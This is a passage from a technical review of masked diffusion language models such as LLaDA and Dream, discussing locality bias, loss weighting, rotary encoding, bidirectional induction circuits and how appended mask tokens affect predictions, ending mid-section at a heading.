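This fits well with Kim and colleagues' runs, in which the network filled in the last position early. No answer text was visible, so the network's preference for that position had to come through the positional encoding. But the encoding does not explain why the network was confident there. That confidence probably came from the training data, where answers so often ended in end-of-text tokens.

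The argument needs one change for Dream because it predicts each masked token from the vector one position to the left. For the first mask, that vector belongs to the last token of the prompt, so the prediction there would differ from the rest even without positional encoding. The same is true of any later mask that directly follows a visible token. This may contribute to Dream's strong left-to-right order, but none of the experiments above tested it.

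DiffusionGemma would fall outside the argument if its canvas began with random tokens, since the positions would then differ in content from the start.

After the sampler has committed a few tokens, the remaining masks still share one input vector and differ only by position. But there is now visible text inside the answer, close to some masks and far from others. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) varied the distance between useful information and a masked answer, and found that this distance affects how well models use the information.

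## Why nearby text counts more than distant text

When a masked diffusion model predicts a token, text close to the mask usually affects the prediction more than text far away. Researchers call this locality bias. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in *Masks Can Be Distracting* by Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues. Every answer in the main experiments is a single token, so there is no decoding order to vary, and any effect of placement must come from the network.

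### Moving the examples and the question

Each prompt contains solved multiple-choice examples and one unsolved question, and the model has to infer the rule from the examples. If the rule is to choose the adjective, for instance, and the options are "knit", "quirky" and "persuade", the answer is B. Piskorz and colleagues wrote eight word tasks of this kind and two distractor tasks in which the rule is to choose the smallest or the largest of three numbers. Pairing each word task with each number task gives 16 combinations, with 1,000 test questions each.

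In one test, a prompt contained 40 distractors and 10 relevant examples, which were kept together in one block. The order within each group stayed fixed, so only the block's position changed. With the question at the end of the prompt, LLaDA and Dream were most accurate when the block came directly before the question, and accuracy fell steadily as the block moved away. Autoregressive models often do well again when the useful text is at the very start of the prompt, which gives a U-shaped accuracy curve, but the diffusion models showed no strong advantage there.

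This result could mean that the models favour text near the mask or text near the end of the prompt. To distinguish the two, Piskorz and colleagues also moved the question. Wherever they put it, accuracy was highest when the relevant block was close to it, so the models favour text near the question rather than near the end of the prompt. Overall accuracy was lowest when the question came at the start. Dream also generally did better when the relevant block was to the left of the mask, as one might expect of a model converted from an autoregressive one.

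The mask and its question always moved together, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of distance to the mask from the effect of distance to the question's words. Interference also changed with distance, because there are 40 irrelevant examples in the same format between the block and the question when the block is at the far end, and none when it is next to the question. Replacing the irrelevant examples with neutral filler of the same length would show how much distance matters by itself.

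Distance alone may matter little. In a standard retrieval test, LLaDA-8B-Base finds a single planted fact every time, wherever it appears within the model's 4,096-token training context. Piskorz and colleagues avoided this test because it is so easy that it wouldn't reveal a bias. Locality bias appears when the model has to combine several examples and ignore others.

A second task gave a similar but weaker result. Each example was a point with three whole-number coordinates and the label "Above" or "Below", and the model had to label a new point. Here every example carried some information, and those closest in space to the new point carried the most. Accuracy dropped when the most informative examples were far from the question in the prompt, though by less than in autoregressive models.

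The one clear exception is LLaDA-MoE-Base, a related model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It was about equally accurate wherever the relevant block was, but much less accurate than its instruction-tuned version. The base model may have learned too little from the examples for their position to matter. Piskorz and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning on contexts of 8,000 tokens made it less sensitive to position, but they describe the whole LLaDA-MoE family as having had this fine-tuning, and the instruction-tuned version has a strong locality bias.

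In *Where to Place the Query?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved only the question within prompts containing four fixed examples, using the base versions of LLaDA and Dream. Attention from the question was strongest to the examples next to it, especially in the deeper layers. But the best place for the question depended on the task. It was the end of the prompt for GSM8K and the beginning for Sudoku. Moving the question had a small effect, with a standard deviation across positions of 1.2 percentage points on GSM8K and 2.4 on Countdown. Choosing different examples gave a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on both.

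These answers have many tokens, so the order in which the sampler fills them also matters. On GSM8K, the sampler filled the answer nearly left to right when the question was at the end of the prompt, and from both edges when it was at the start. The accuracy differences that Li, Li and colleagues measured therefore combine a positional bias with an ordering bias. The two biases can be linked, since moving part of the prompt was enough to change the filling order.

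### Influence is not the same as use

Piskorz and colleagues also used gradient attribution to estimate how strongly each part of the prompt influences the predicted answer's logit, the score that the softmax turns into a probability. This time they shuffled the relevant examples and distractors together into 30 random orders and used 20 test questions per task.

When the question was at the right end, the gradients were large for the examples near it and rose again at the start of the prompt, where relevant examples had helped accuracy least. When the question was at the left end, the gradients were largest near it and did not rise again at the far end. The extra influence therefore seems to come from being at the beginning of the text, not from being farthest from the mask.

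Text can influence the model's output without helping it answer correctly. Suppose a small change to the first example raises the logits of A, B and C by the same amount. The gradient for that example is large, but the ranking of the three options stays the same. This could happen if the first example shows that an answer is a capital letter in brackets but not which letter is right. The gradient prompts also had relevant examples and distractors in every position, so the curve shows a position's average influence, whereas the accuracy experiment measured what the model gained from relevant text there.

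LLaDA-MoE-Base has the same mismatch. Its accuracy hardly depended on where the relevant block was, but its gradients were still largest at the two ends. Looking only at the gradients would have suggested a locality bias that did not appear in the accuracy results.

### Does the loss weight cause it?

Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the bias toward nearby text comes from the weight $1/t$ in the training loss, which makes each prediction count for more when few tokens are masked. The neighbouring words are then usually enough to guess the missing one, so training may teach the model to rely on nearby text. They present this as a hypothesis and say the mechanisms behind the bias remain unclear.

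The total weight is about the same at every masking level, so the weighting does not make nearly complete texts dominate training. Without the weighting, a text with 90% of its tokens masked would count nine times as much as one with 10% masked.

A short calculation, which does not come from Piskorz and colleagues, shows how much this changes the context that the model trains on. Take a position away from the edges of the text. It is masked with probability $t$, and at least one of the two tokens directly beside it is visible with probability $1-t^2$. With $t$ uniform between 0 and 1, the share of the total loss weight that falls on predictions with at least one visible neighbour is

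$$\frac{\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\cdot t\,(1-t^2)\,dt}{\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\cdot t\,dt} = 1-\frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Without the weight, the factor $1/t$ disappears and the share is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 t\,(1-t^2)\,dt}{\int_0^1 t\,dt} = \frac{1/4}{1/2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

So the weight raises the share from a half to two thirds, which is in the direction the hypothesis requires. But it also raises the weighted chance that any other token is visible, however far away, from 1/3 to 1/2. Because the weight makes text at every distance more visible, it can favour nearby text only if the structure of language already makes nearby text more useful.

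The calculation also concerns immediate neighbours, whereas the placement experiments moved text past dozens of examples. At least one token within 25 positions on either side is visible 98% of the time with the weight and 96% without it, so the weight makes almost no difference at that scale. None of these figures measures what a network learns from the context it sees, so they don't rule the hypothesis out.

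Dream needs a separate calculation because its loss has a different weight. For a mask at position $n$, Ye and colleagues use

$$w = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\ \text{visible}} p\,(1-p)^{|n-i|-1}$$

where $p$ sets how quickly a visible token's contribution shrinks with distance. Suppose $p = 0.5$, a value chosen here only for illustration. A mask whose only visible text is the two tokens beside it has weight 0.5. A mask with everything visible except the four nearest tokens on each side has weight of only about 0.06. The table applies the earlier calculation to all three cases.

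| Loss weight | At least one neighbour visible | Left neighbour visible | A distant token visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| $1/t$ (LLaDA) | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Dream's, with $p = 0.5$ | 85% | 63% | 50% |

Only Dream's loss weight depends on whether text is near or distant. The loss weight therefore more plausibly explains the bias toward nearby text in Dream than in LLaDA, although Piskorz and colleagues proposed this explanation for masked diffusion models in general.

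There is also a theoretical objection. *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Hong, Lee et al., 2026) proves that removing the weight, or drawing some masking levels more often than others, does not change the best possible solution for a model with unlimited capacity that does not receive $t$ as an input. Each partly masked text is a separate prediction problem, and such a model can solve all of them perfectly, however heavily each is weighted. The weight can therefore cause a bias only because real networks have limited capacity and training. LLaDA has both limits, so the proof narrows the hypothesis but does not refute it.

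A measurement by Hong and colleagues weakens it further. Using a trained model, they computed the training gradient for several versions of one text, each with a single mask, and compared the sum of these gradients with the gradient for one version that had all the masks at once. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, was 0.999 for two masks and 0.976 for 32, which is a quarter of the tokens in these 128-token texts. If nearly complete texts push the network in almost the same direction as texts with a quarter of their tokens missing, giving the nearly complete ones extra weight should not teach the network anything very different. However, the model was already trained, and the directions may differ more at the start of training.

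### Local structure in language

Neighbouring words constrain one another more than distant ones do, so a model could learn a locality bias from its training data under almost any loss function.

Hong and colleagues tested how much nearby text contributes to learning. They chose one mask in a text, hid eight more tokens within a given distance of it, and compared the training gradient for that mask before and after. When they hid the four tokens on each side, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.11, so the gradient changed almost completely. The similarity was 0.46 when they drew the eight tokens from within 8 positions, 0.84 within 32, and 0.94 within 128. They hid eight tokens each time, so the difference comes from the tokens' distance.

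This shows that a trained model learns mostly from nearby text, but not why, because a model with a locality bias from some other cause could give the same result.

Training a model on data without local structure is more informative. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial languages in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*. They generated several independent streams of symbols and interleaved them, taking one symbol from each stream in turn. With three streams, the two symbols just before any position come from the other streams and give no information about it, so the useful symbols are three or more places back. For the control language, they placed the same streams one after another, which made the dependencies local.

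They made eight such pairs of languages, with up to nine streams. GPT-2, an autoregressive model, eventually learned all of them almost perfectly, but it learned the interleaved languages more slowly than the controls, and the delay grew with the number of streams. DeBERTa, a masked language model with attention in both directions, learned both kinds equally easily.

If this carries over to LLaDA, bidirectional attention and masked training do not by themselves produce a preference for nearby text, and the data are the more likely cause. But it may not carry over, because DeBERTa is not a diffusion model and encodes position differently from LLaDA. The languages also had only six symbols, and the useful context was at most a few places away. McInnerney and colleagues measured how fast a model learns a language, whereas Piskorz and colleagues measured how a finished model uses its prompt.

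*Lost in the Middle* (2025) also links positional biases to the training data. Models trained on tasks that mostly required recent information developed a bias toward recent text, while those trained on tasks that required information from far back developed a bias toward the beginning. Models with a bidirectional encoder had weaker positional biases.

### Rotary encoding

The third possible cause is the positional encoding. A bidirectional network has no other source of word order, so any effect of distance must depend on it. It is not yet known whether rotary encoding itself favours nearby text or whether the network learned to use it that way.

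Rotary encoding divides queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own rate $\theta_l$. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) restates a known limit on the attention score between two tokens at distance $\Delta$:

$$|q^\top R_{\Delta}\,k| \le C\sum_{j=1}^{d/2}\Big|\sum_{l=1}^{j}e^{i\theta_l\Delta}\Big|$$

Here $C$ depends on the query and key, and $d$ is their length. As the distance grows, the pairs rotate by increasingly different angles, so the terms of the inner sum partly cancel and the limit falls. *Beyond Sequential Distance* concludes that rotary encoding has a strong built-in bias toward local context.

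But the formula gives only an upper limit, and actual scores may be far below it at short distances or close to it at long ones. The effect also depends on which pairs a head uses. A pair that rotates by 1 radian per token points in nearly the opposite direction after three tokens, while one that rotates by 0.0001 radians per token has turned by less than 6 degrees after a thousand. A head that relies on slowly rotating pairs can therefore compare distant tokens almost as well as adjacent ones.

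Networks may have to rely on slower-rotating dimensions at long range. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, found that the fast-rotating dimensions did not help three large language models answer questions about long contexts. Having fewer usable dimensions could make distant text harder to pick out among distractors, even if a head can still find a single obvious fact.

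LLaDA retrieves information perfectly within its trained length, so rotary encoding does not stop it from retrieving distant text. *LongLLaDA* (2025) reports that beyond that length the model's output stays stable, but the model can retrieve information only from a limited range of distances, which the paper calls "local perception". This failure involves distances absent from training, so it can't explain a bias in prompts that fit within the trained length.

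Fine-tuning LLaDA-Base to ignore surplus masks also reduced the bias. The rotary encoding did not change, so it alone does not determine the size of the bias.

### A training comparison that could separate the causes

Comparing LLaDA and Dream can't settle the question, because they differ in too many ways and their developers have not published full details of their training data. Researchers would need to train new models that differ in one respect at a time and run the placement test on each.

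One pair of models would be trained on the same data with the same masks, but only one model's loss would include the weight $1/t$. The unweighted loss is a reasonable objective. *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (2025) derives a family of weighted losses for masked diffusion and shows that one of them reduces to unweighted cross-entropy. Hong and colleagues have already trained small models both ways and compared how quickly their validation loss fell. Running the placement test on such models would directly test the hypothesis.

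Their preferred training method would not be a clean substitute, because it drops the weight but also draws $t$ mostly from values near 0.5. This raises the share of predictions with a visible neighbour to about 72%, more than with the weight $1/t$. If a higher share produced locality bias, this method should make models worse at using distant text. Yet in models that Hong and colleagues converted from GPT-2 Large, it raised accuracy from 2% to 10% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage that was designed so that the final sentence alone does not give enough context. The models also improved on most other tests, so the gain may only reflect faster learning.

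A second pair of models would differ in training data, with one trained on artificial text in which the useful token is usually close and the other on text in which it is equally likely to be at any distance. A third pair would compare rotary encoding with another way of representing position. The three explanations predict different results for these experiments.

| Cause of the bias | Without the $1/t$ weight | With useful text equally often at every distance | Without rotary encoding |
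|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weight | shrinks | disappears | little change |
| Local structure of language | little change | disappears | little change |
| Rotary encoding | little change | remains | shrinks |

The predictions in the middle column are the same for the loss weight and the structure of language, because the weight can favour nearby text only where nearby text is more useful. The causes may also combine. If they do, more than one change would shrink the bias, and researchers would have to train models with several changes at once.

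Models that learn at different speeds should be compared at the same validation loss as well as after the same number of steps. Otherwise a weaker model could seem less biased only because it uses all of its context poorly, as may be the case with LLaDA-MoE-Base. The small models that Hong and colleagues trained have about 100 million parameters, which makes such experiments affordable. Models of that size may be unable to infer a rule from ten examples, so the placement test would need an easier task, such as recalling which word appeared next to a given name.

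## A copying circuit that works in both directions

Recalling which word appeared next to a given name is a simple case of induction, in which a language model finds an earlier passage that resembles the current one and copies a token from it. Catruna and Radoi (2026) traced how small masked diffusion models do this. They trained attention-only autoregressive and diffusion models with matched architectures of one to three layers. These models lack MLP layers, the parts of a standard Transformer that process each position separately.

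To test induction, Catruna and Radoi used sequences of random tokens in which a passage occurs twice. Random tokens don't follow the patterns of ordinary language, so the model has to copy the answer from the other occurrence. They measured how much the repetition helps in nats, the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms. A score near zero means that it hardly helps, and each additional nat multiplies the advantage of the correct token by about 2.7.

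### The autoregressive version

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes how autoregressive models perform induction, which means predicting "b" after "a" when "a b" appeared earlier in the text. The mechanism uses two attention heads in separate layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position to its right, so the residual stream at "b" contains the information that "a" came before it. In the second layer, an induction head at the later "a" attends to that position and outputs its token, "b".

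*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that these heads form during a short phase of training in which models also become much better at using their context. After that phase, the models did worse on tokens that broke an earlier pattern, as a copying mechanism would, for instance when "a" was followed by something other than "b".

This version relies on a visible token at the current position, because the induction head uses that "a" to find the earlier "a". A masked diffusion model, however, has only a mask at the position it needs to predict.

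### Building the search from the neighbours

Suppose a text contains the passage W X A Y R in full, and again with its middle token masked, as W X [M] Y R. In the diffusion models, the circuit that Catruna and Radoi found restores A as follows.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes the left neighbour, X, into the residual stream at the mask, and a next-token head writes the right neighbour, Y. The two heads do the same at every other position, so the residual stream at the intact A also records X on its left and Y on its right.
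2. In the second layer, one induction head compares left neighbours and another compares right neighbours. Both find that the mask matches the position of A, and attend to it.
3. The induction heads copy what they find, which raises the logit of A at the mask.

None of these steps depends on whether the intact copy comes before or after the masked one.

Some algebra shows why the query has to come from the neighbours. After the first layer, the residual streams at the mask (position $i$) and at the intact answer (position $j$) are roughly

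$$r_i = e_{M} + p_i + \ell(X) + \rho(Y), \qquad r_j = e_{A} + p_j + \ell(X) + \rho(Y)$$

Here $e$ is a token's own vector, $p$ is a vector for its position, and $\ell$ and $\rho$ are what the previous-token and next-token heads write. The induction head's attention score is $r_i^\top W r_j$, where $W$ combines its query and key weights. Multiplying this out gives 16 terms. Four contain $e_M$, which is the same at every mask and so can't help identify the matching passage. Another four contain $p_i$, which depends on the mask's position but not on the surrounding text. Only the eight terms with $\ell(X)$ or $\rho(Y)$ on the mask's side can direct the head to the matching passage.

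The positional encoding matters one layer earlier, where the neighbour heads use it to find the token directly beside each mask.

The weights of the trained models fit this account. Catruna and Radoi split the attention scores into such terms for every induction head they had selected in six diffusion models. They used variants without layer normalisation, a rescaling step in standard Transformers that makes this kind of split inexact. In every case, the largest term was one in which the same first-layer head supplied both sides, such as $\ell(X)^\top W \ell(X)$ for a head that compares left neighbours. This term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other term stayed below 2.4. Attention passes scores through a softmax, so a contribution of 2.7 multiplies a position's weight relative to the others by about 15, and one of 8.3 by about 4,000.

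The copying step is less exact. In one representative induction head, attending to a token tended to raise that token's logit, as the circuit requires. But over the whole vocabulary, the copied token got the highest logit for only about one source token in five, so a single head of this kind would often fail to determine the model's prediction by itself.

The circuit needs two layers because the second uses the first layer's output. In a one-layer model, the query at the mask contains only the mask's vector and position, so the head cannot search for a passage with the same neighbours as the mask.

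### Removing heads and hiding text

The scores below come from models of different depths and from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Condition | Induction score (nats) |
|---|---|
| Diffusion, intact copy before the mask | 4.13 |
| Diffusion, intact copy after the mask | 4.07 |
| Diffusion, only left context visible | 2.23 |
| Autoregressive | 3.46 |
| Diffusion, two layers, 90% masking, two tokens visible on each side | 4.71 |
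| Diffusion, two layers, nearby tokens masked | about 0.5 |

The first two scores correspond to factors of about 62 and 59, so the diffusion models copy almost equally well in both directions.

Ablation shows that the neighbour heads cause much of this effect. In the two-layer models, removing one neighbour head lowered the score by about 2 nats. If the score started at a little over 4, about half remained, close to the 2.23 that the diffusion models score when only the left context is visible. The left and right cues therefore seem to contribute about equally, and each can partly support copying without the other.

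Catruna and Radoi also used conflict prompts, in which the two neighbours point to different answers. Suppose one passage contains X A, another contains B Y, and the masked text reads X [M] Y. The left neighbour supports A and the right neighbour supports B. If separate heads carry the two cues, removing the previous-token head should favour B, and removing the next-token head should favour A. Ordinary repeats can't test this because both neighbours support the same token.

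Copying depends much more on the tokens near the mask than on the total amount of visible text. Catruna and Radoi kept the five-token window W X [M] Y R intact, with its two visible tokens on each side of the mask, and masked more and more of the rest. The score of the two-layer models rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71, as masking reached 90%, possibly because masking removes other passages that compete for attention. Masking the nearby tokens instead lowered the score to about 0.5. The same models do still register how much of the text is masked, and they become less certain as that share grows.

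With only left context, the diffusion models copied less well than the autoregressive ones, scoring 2.23 against 3.46, so their advantage comes from using context on both sides of the mask. Training may explain some of the gap, because an autoregressive model is trained to predict from left context alone at every position, while random masking rarely hides everything to the right of a mask and nothing to its left. An autoregressive model also has the token it needs to search for at its current position, whereas a diffusion model must first move that token into the mask position.

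### From neighbour dependence to filling order

Catruna and Radoi measured predictions at single masks, so any effect on the commit order is an inference. In repeated text, this circuit makes predictions more certain at masks with visible neighbours, so a confidence-based sampler, which fills the mask with the most certain prediction, would probably fill those masks earlier.

Suppose a seven-token answer repeats a passage from the prompt, and the sampler has already filled positions 1, 5 and 7. The scores above roughly indicate how much copying would help at the remaining masks.

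| Mask | Left neighbour | Right neighbour | Likely help from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | visible | visible | about 4 nats |
| 2 | visible | masked | about 2 nats |
| 4 | masked | visible | about 2 nats |
| 3 | masked | masked | about 0.5 nats |

If nothing else distinguished the masks, the sampler would fill position 6 first, then 2 or 4. Filling either gives position 3 a visible neighbour, so the last two masks would get about equal help, and either could come next. In general, the sampler would close single gaps first and then work outwards from visible text. This resembles the spreading from an inserted token that Huang and colleagues observed in LLaDA. It also fits the report in *d²Cache* (2025) that 90% of tokens land within ten positions of the previous one.

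But such an order does not require a copying circuit. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) argues that predictions are generally sharper close to visible tokens. Its formal argument rests on assumptions that the paper itself describes as rather strong, but the basic point applies to new text as well as repeated text. The copying circuit helps only with repeated text, such as the names and numbers that an answer to a maths problem takes from the question. Most of the reasoning in such an answer is new. If the circuit matters for the commit order, the tendency to fill neighbours first should be stronger in repeated passages than in new ones, and removing the neighbour heads should weaken that tendency mainly in the repeated passages.

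The near-equal scores in the two directions also suggest that this circuit alone does not favor left-to-right order. A visible token in the middle of an answer would help predict the masked token on its left about as much as the one on its right.

A symmetric circuit can still produce a left-to-right order if the visible text is on the left, as it usually is in generation. At the first step, only the first mask is next to a visible token, the last token of the prompt. Once the sampler fills that mask, the second mask is next to a visible token too, and so on along the answer. If the prompt came after the answer, the same circuit would favour filling from right to left.

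Some observations of larger models fit this. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) gave a masked diffusion model 100 prompts, each followed by 128 masks, and examined its predictions after a single pass. Predictions at early positions were sharper and more specific to the prompt, while frequent tokens, punctuation and end-of-text tokens increasingly dominated further away. When Li, Li and colleagues moved the question to the start of the prompt, the sampler filled the answer from both edges. If the answer moved with the question, it had visible text on both sides, and a symmetric mechanism would produce that order.

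The circuit does not explain why LLaDA starts at the last position, which has no visible text next to it, but it could help explain what happens afterwards. Suppose the last two positions of an answer already hold end-of-text tokens. The mask before them has an end-of-text token as its right neighbour, and so does the second-to-last position. An induction head that compares right neighbours would match the two and copy another end-of-text token into the mask. Repeated many times, this would produce the long run of end-of-text tokens that Kim and colleagues saw growing back towards the prompt. However, LLaDA's fine-tuning data contained such runs as padding, so the model could have learned them directly.

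### Evidence from larger networks

It is not known whether LLaDA or Dream contains this circuit, since no replication in either model has appeared. Both have many more layers than the small networks and, unlike them, have MLP layers and use rotary encoding instead of adding a vector for each position. These differences could matter, although rotary encoding should not be an obstacle in principle, because a head can use it to favour the adjacent position.

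Natural language may be a bigger obstacle. In a sequence of random tokens, one neighbour is usually enough to identify the matching passage. But if a mask in English text sits between "the" and "of", a head that compares left neighbours would divide its attention among every word that follows "the", and one that compares right neighbours among every word before "of". A word that fits on both sides would get support from both heads, but its lead over other candidates could be small. A larger model would probably have to match longer stretches of text or use their meaning.

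The closest parallel in larger networks comes from protein language models. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied two of them in *Induction Meets Biology*, ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million). Both have bidirectional attention and MLP layers, and both learned to restore masked amino acids, the units of a protein sequence. Each test sequence contained a segment that occurred twice, with one amino acid masked in one copy. The models restored the masked amino acid at least 99% of the time when the copies were identical and about 79% of the time when some amino acids differed.

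Pomerants and colleagues looked for the components responsible by estimating how much the prediction would change if a component's activation were replaced with its activation on a sequence with an altered second copy. In ESM-3, repeated searches consistently selected 149 of the 1,152 attention heads. Of these, 99 attend to positions at fixed distances, 43 favour particular amino acids, and seven are induction heads, which attend from the mask to the matching position in the other copy. The induction heads, in the middle layers, are also the first attention heads to directly promote the correct answer. This larger network therefore has the same two stages, in which some heads gather nearby context and later heads find the match and copy from it.

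The circuit in the protein models also does things that the small text models do not. The heads that attend at fixed distances influence the MLP layers more strongly than they directly influence the induction heads, so information about the neighbours seems to reach the induction heads partly through the MLPs. In the harder test, the mask stood next to an amino acid that differed between the copies, so at least one adjacent cue was wrong. The models still succeeded in about four cases out of five, so they can't rely only on exact matches with both adjacent tokens.

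The MLPs also make it harder to predict filling order from copying. Some MLP neurons that are active inside repeated segments work against the correct answer, and the last MLP layer appears to reduce confidence in it. A sampler ranks masks by the network's final confidence, so a mask with a strong signal from the induction heads may not be filled first. The protein experiments also masked only one amino acid at a time, so they don't show how copying changes when neighbouring amino acids are masked too.

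The closest experiment on LLaDA-8B itself removed whole groups of heads. Jeon and Ham (2026), in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, built artificial documents with masked tokens in the middle and the information needed to fill them on both sides, at varying distances. They ranked the heads in each layer by average attention distance, then zeroed the outputs of either the top or the bottom quarter. Removing the long-range heads reduced accuracy considerably more than removing the short-range ones, and the difference grew with the distance between the information and the masks.

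This shows that long-range heads matter for using distant information, as induction heads would if the copy were far away. But in the small circuit, the short-range neighbour heads are just as necessary, because without them the induction heads have nothing to match. Jeon and Ham's result doesn't settle whether LLaDA works this way, since their task didn't require the model to complete a repeated passage, and they removed a quarter of the heads in every layer at once. Average distance is also an imprecise way to find induction heads, because a head that always attends to the same distant token would rank high without comparing any passages.

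## How the number of masks affects every prediction

The copying circuit still works when 90% of the text is masked, as long as the tokens beside the mask are visible. Other predictions are less stable. The chosen answer length sets how many masks the input starts with, and changing that number alone can make a correct prediction wrong.

### Adding masks that hide nothing

Piskorz and colleagues showed this in *Masks Can Be Distracting* with the word tasks from their locality experiments. They shuffled 10 relevant examples among 40 distractors, put the question at the end and appended varying numbers of masks. They ran the network once and scored only its most likely token at the first mask, which stood for the one-token answer. The extra masks hid none of the prompt, and with a single pass, no commit order could affect the result.

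Adding masks lowered accuracy by up to 23 percentage points in LLaDA-8B-Base and 27 in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, although the researchers had expected the extra masks to make the model use its context more evenly. With around 20 added masks, Dream lost about 6 points in its base version and 8 in its instruction-tuned version. The researchers suggest that masks affect Dream less because its weights came from an autoregressive model.

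Any long run of identical tokens might confuse a model, so the test was repeated with dots instead of masks. With dots, LLaDA base lost at most 3 points and LLaDA Instruct at most 10. In Dream, dots and masks had similar effects.

The dots test also used a different prompt format. It put the answer's mask inside a pair of brackets, which showed that the answer was one token long. The mask test left out the closing bracket, so the prompt didn't fix the answer's length. LLaDA's accuracy was mostly the same in both formats when the mask test used only two masks, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Placing the extra masks after a visible closing bracket would be a cleaner comparison.

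Unfamiliar input could explain the base model's loss of accuracy, because random masking during pretraining almost never produces a long visible text followed by a long run of masks. It is less likely to explain the Instruct model's loss, which was even larger, because that model saw many such inputs in fine-tuning, where only the responses contained masks.

Piskorz and colleagues argue that masks distract the network from the relevant text. As evidence, they appended 50 masks and calculated the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to every other token. The table gives the average per token, on a scale from 0 to 1.

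| Model | Appended masks | Last 50 text tokens | All text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 0.234 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| LLaDA-8B Instruct | 0.220 | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Dream, base | 0.282 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Dream, instruction-tuned | 0.144 | 0.030 | 0.018 |

A mask had at least 3.8 times the influence of a text token at a similar distance, so proximity doesn't explain the difference. The base version of Dream had the largest gradients for masks but lost little accuracy, so large gradients don't predict how much masks reduce accuracy.

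Masks could affect predictions by drawing attention away from the text. Softmax weights add up to 1, so every additional token takes some weight from the others. If each mask receives 1% of the weight that the whole text receives, the text gets 91% of the attention with 10 masks but only 33% with 200. In *Elastic-dLLM*'s (2026) attention maps from the middle of generation, masks attend mainly to other masks nearby and only weakly to decoded tokens. This pattern would make the problem worse, because the answer position is itself a mask and appended masks could take much of its attention. However, *Elastic-dLLM* did not relate these maps to accuracy.

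If masks interfere with the use of context, they should do the most harm where context matters most. In LLaDA, masks generally did more harm as Piskorz and colleagues added distractors to the prompt. Across a wider set of tasks, they also measured how much 20 further examples improved performance and how much 200 masks reduced it. The correlation coefficients are only −0.15 and −0.16, so the benefit from context explains about 2% of the variation in the harm from masks, although they call the correlation strong in the main text.

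The number of masks may also act as a cue to the length of the answer. In a version of GSM8K, the models received a partial solution and had to produce only the final number. The instruction-tuned models did worst at around 25 to 30 masks, whereas their accuracy would have fallen steadily with more masks if the masks were simply a distraction. Piskorz and colleagues speculate that a few masks suggest a short answer and many suggest a full solution, while 25 to 30 could mean either. The models could have learned this from the fine-tuning data, where a response always had at least as many masks as it needed.

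### Filling the masks in and training the model to ignore them

Accuracy largely recovers when the model fills in the masks over 40 steps instead of one. Filling in the positions with the most confident predictions first works better than choosing positions at random. This fits the distraction account, because many of the other masks may be gone by the time the sampler fills in the answer. However, each filled position also adds visible text, such as the missing bracket, so the recovery could come from the new text as well as from having fewer masks.

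In *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware*, Rossi, Cirò and colleagues (2026) ran LLaDA once, estimated the length of the answer from the model's probabilities for the end-of-text token, and cut off the masks beyond that point before generation started. On IfEval, which tests instruction following, this shortened the average input from 1,367 to 222 tokens and raised accuracy from 48.0% to 54.6%. On GSM8K, the input shrank from 397 to 279 tokens and accuracy went from 56.2% to 54.6%, which was not a statistically significant change. So surplus masks do not always lower accuracy when the sampler eventually fills them. Accuracy on IfEval may also have risen because a shorter answer leaves the sampler fewer places to commit end-of-text tokens early.

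Piskorz and colleagues also trained LLaDA to give the same predictions whatever the number of masks. Their mask-agnostic loss uses two copies of each training example, with the same prompt and the same partly masked answer but different numbers of masks appended. It combines two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MA}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}} = \frac{p}{n}\sum_{j}\mathrm{TV}\big(p_\theta(x_j\mid \tilde{x}_1),\; p_\theta(x_j\mid \tilde{x}_2)\big)$$

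The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, is the usual penalty for low probabilities on the correct tokens, averaged over both copies. The second compares the predictions for the two copies, $\tilde{x}_1$ and $\tilde{x}_2$, at each of the $n$ masked answer positions. TV is the total variation distance, computed here as the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. If the model gives the options A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 with two masks, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with 200, the distance is 0.6. The factor $p$ is the masking probability, so the second term counts most when little of the answer is visible.

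Training small add-on matrices for about 1,200 steps on general instruction data, with up to 600 appended masks, made accuracy on the word tasks depend much less on the number of masks. Training with the first term alone did not have this effect, even though it also varied the number of masks. The two versions used different learning rates, but the first-term version used the lower rate for the base model and the higher rate for Instruct, so the learning rate is unlikely to explain both results.

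The fix only partly works. When the models decoded in two, four or six steps, the relative drop from best to worst accuracy shrank from 15.5% to 7.9% for the base model and from 27.5% to 17.0% for Instruct. On GSM8K, accuracy became steadier but lower overall, though it was no longer lower when Piskorz and colleagues trained on GSM8K problems instead.

The mask-agnostic loss also weakened locality bias, though it slightly lowered the Instruct model's accuracy. Appending masks to the original LLaDA had also made accuracy more even across positions, but mainly by lowering it everywhere. The training result is therefore better evidence that sensitivity to masks and reliance on nearby text are connected. It also shows that training can reduce this sensitivity without changing the architecture, although it does not show which components changed.

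### The mask fraction as an implicit timestep

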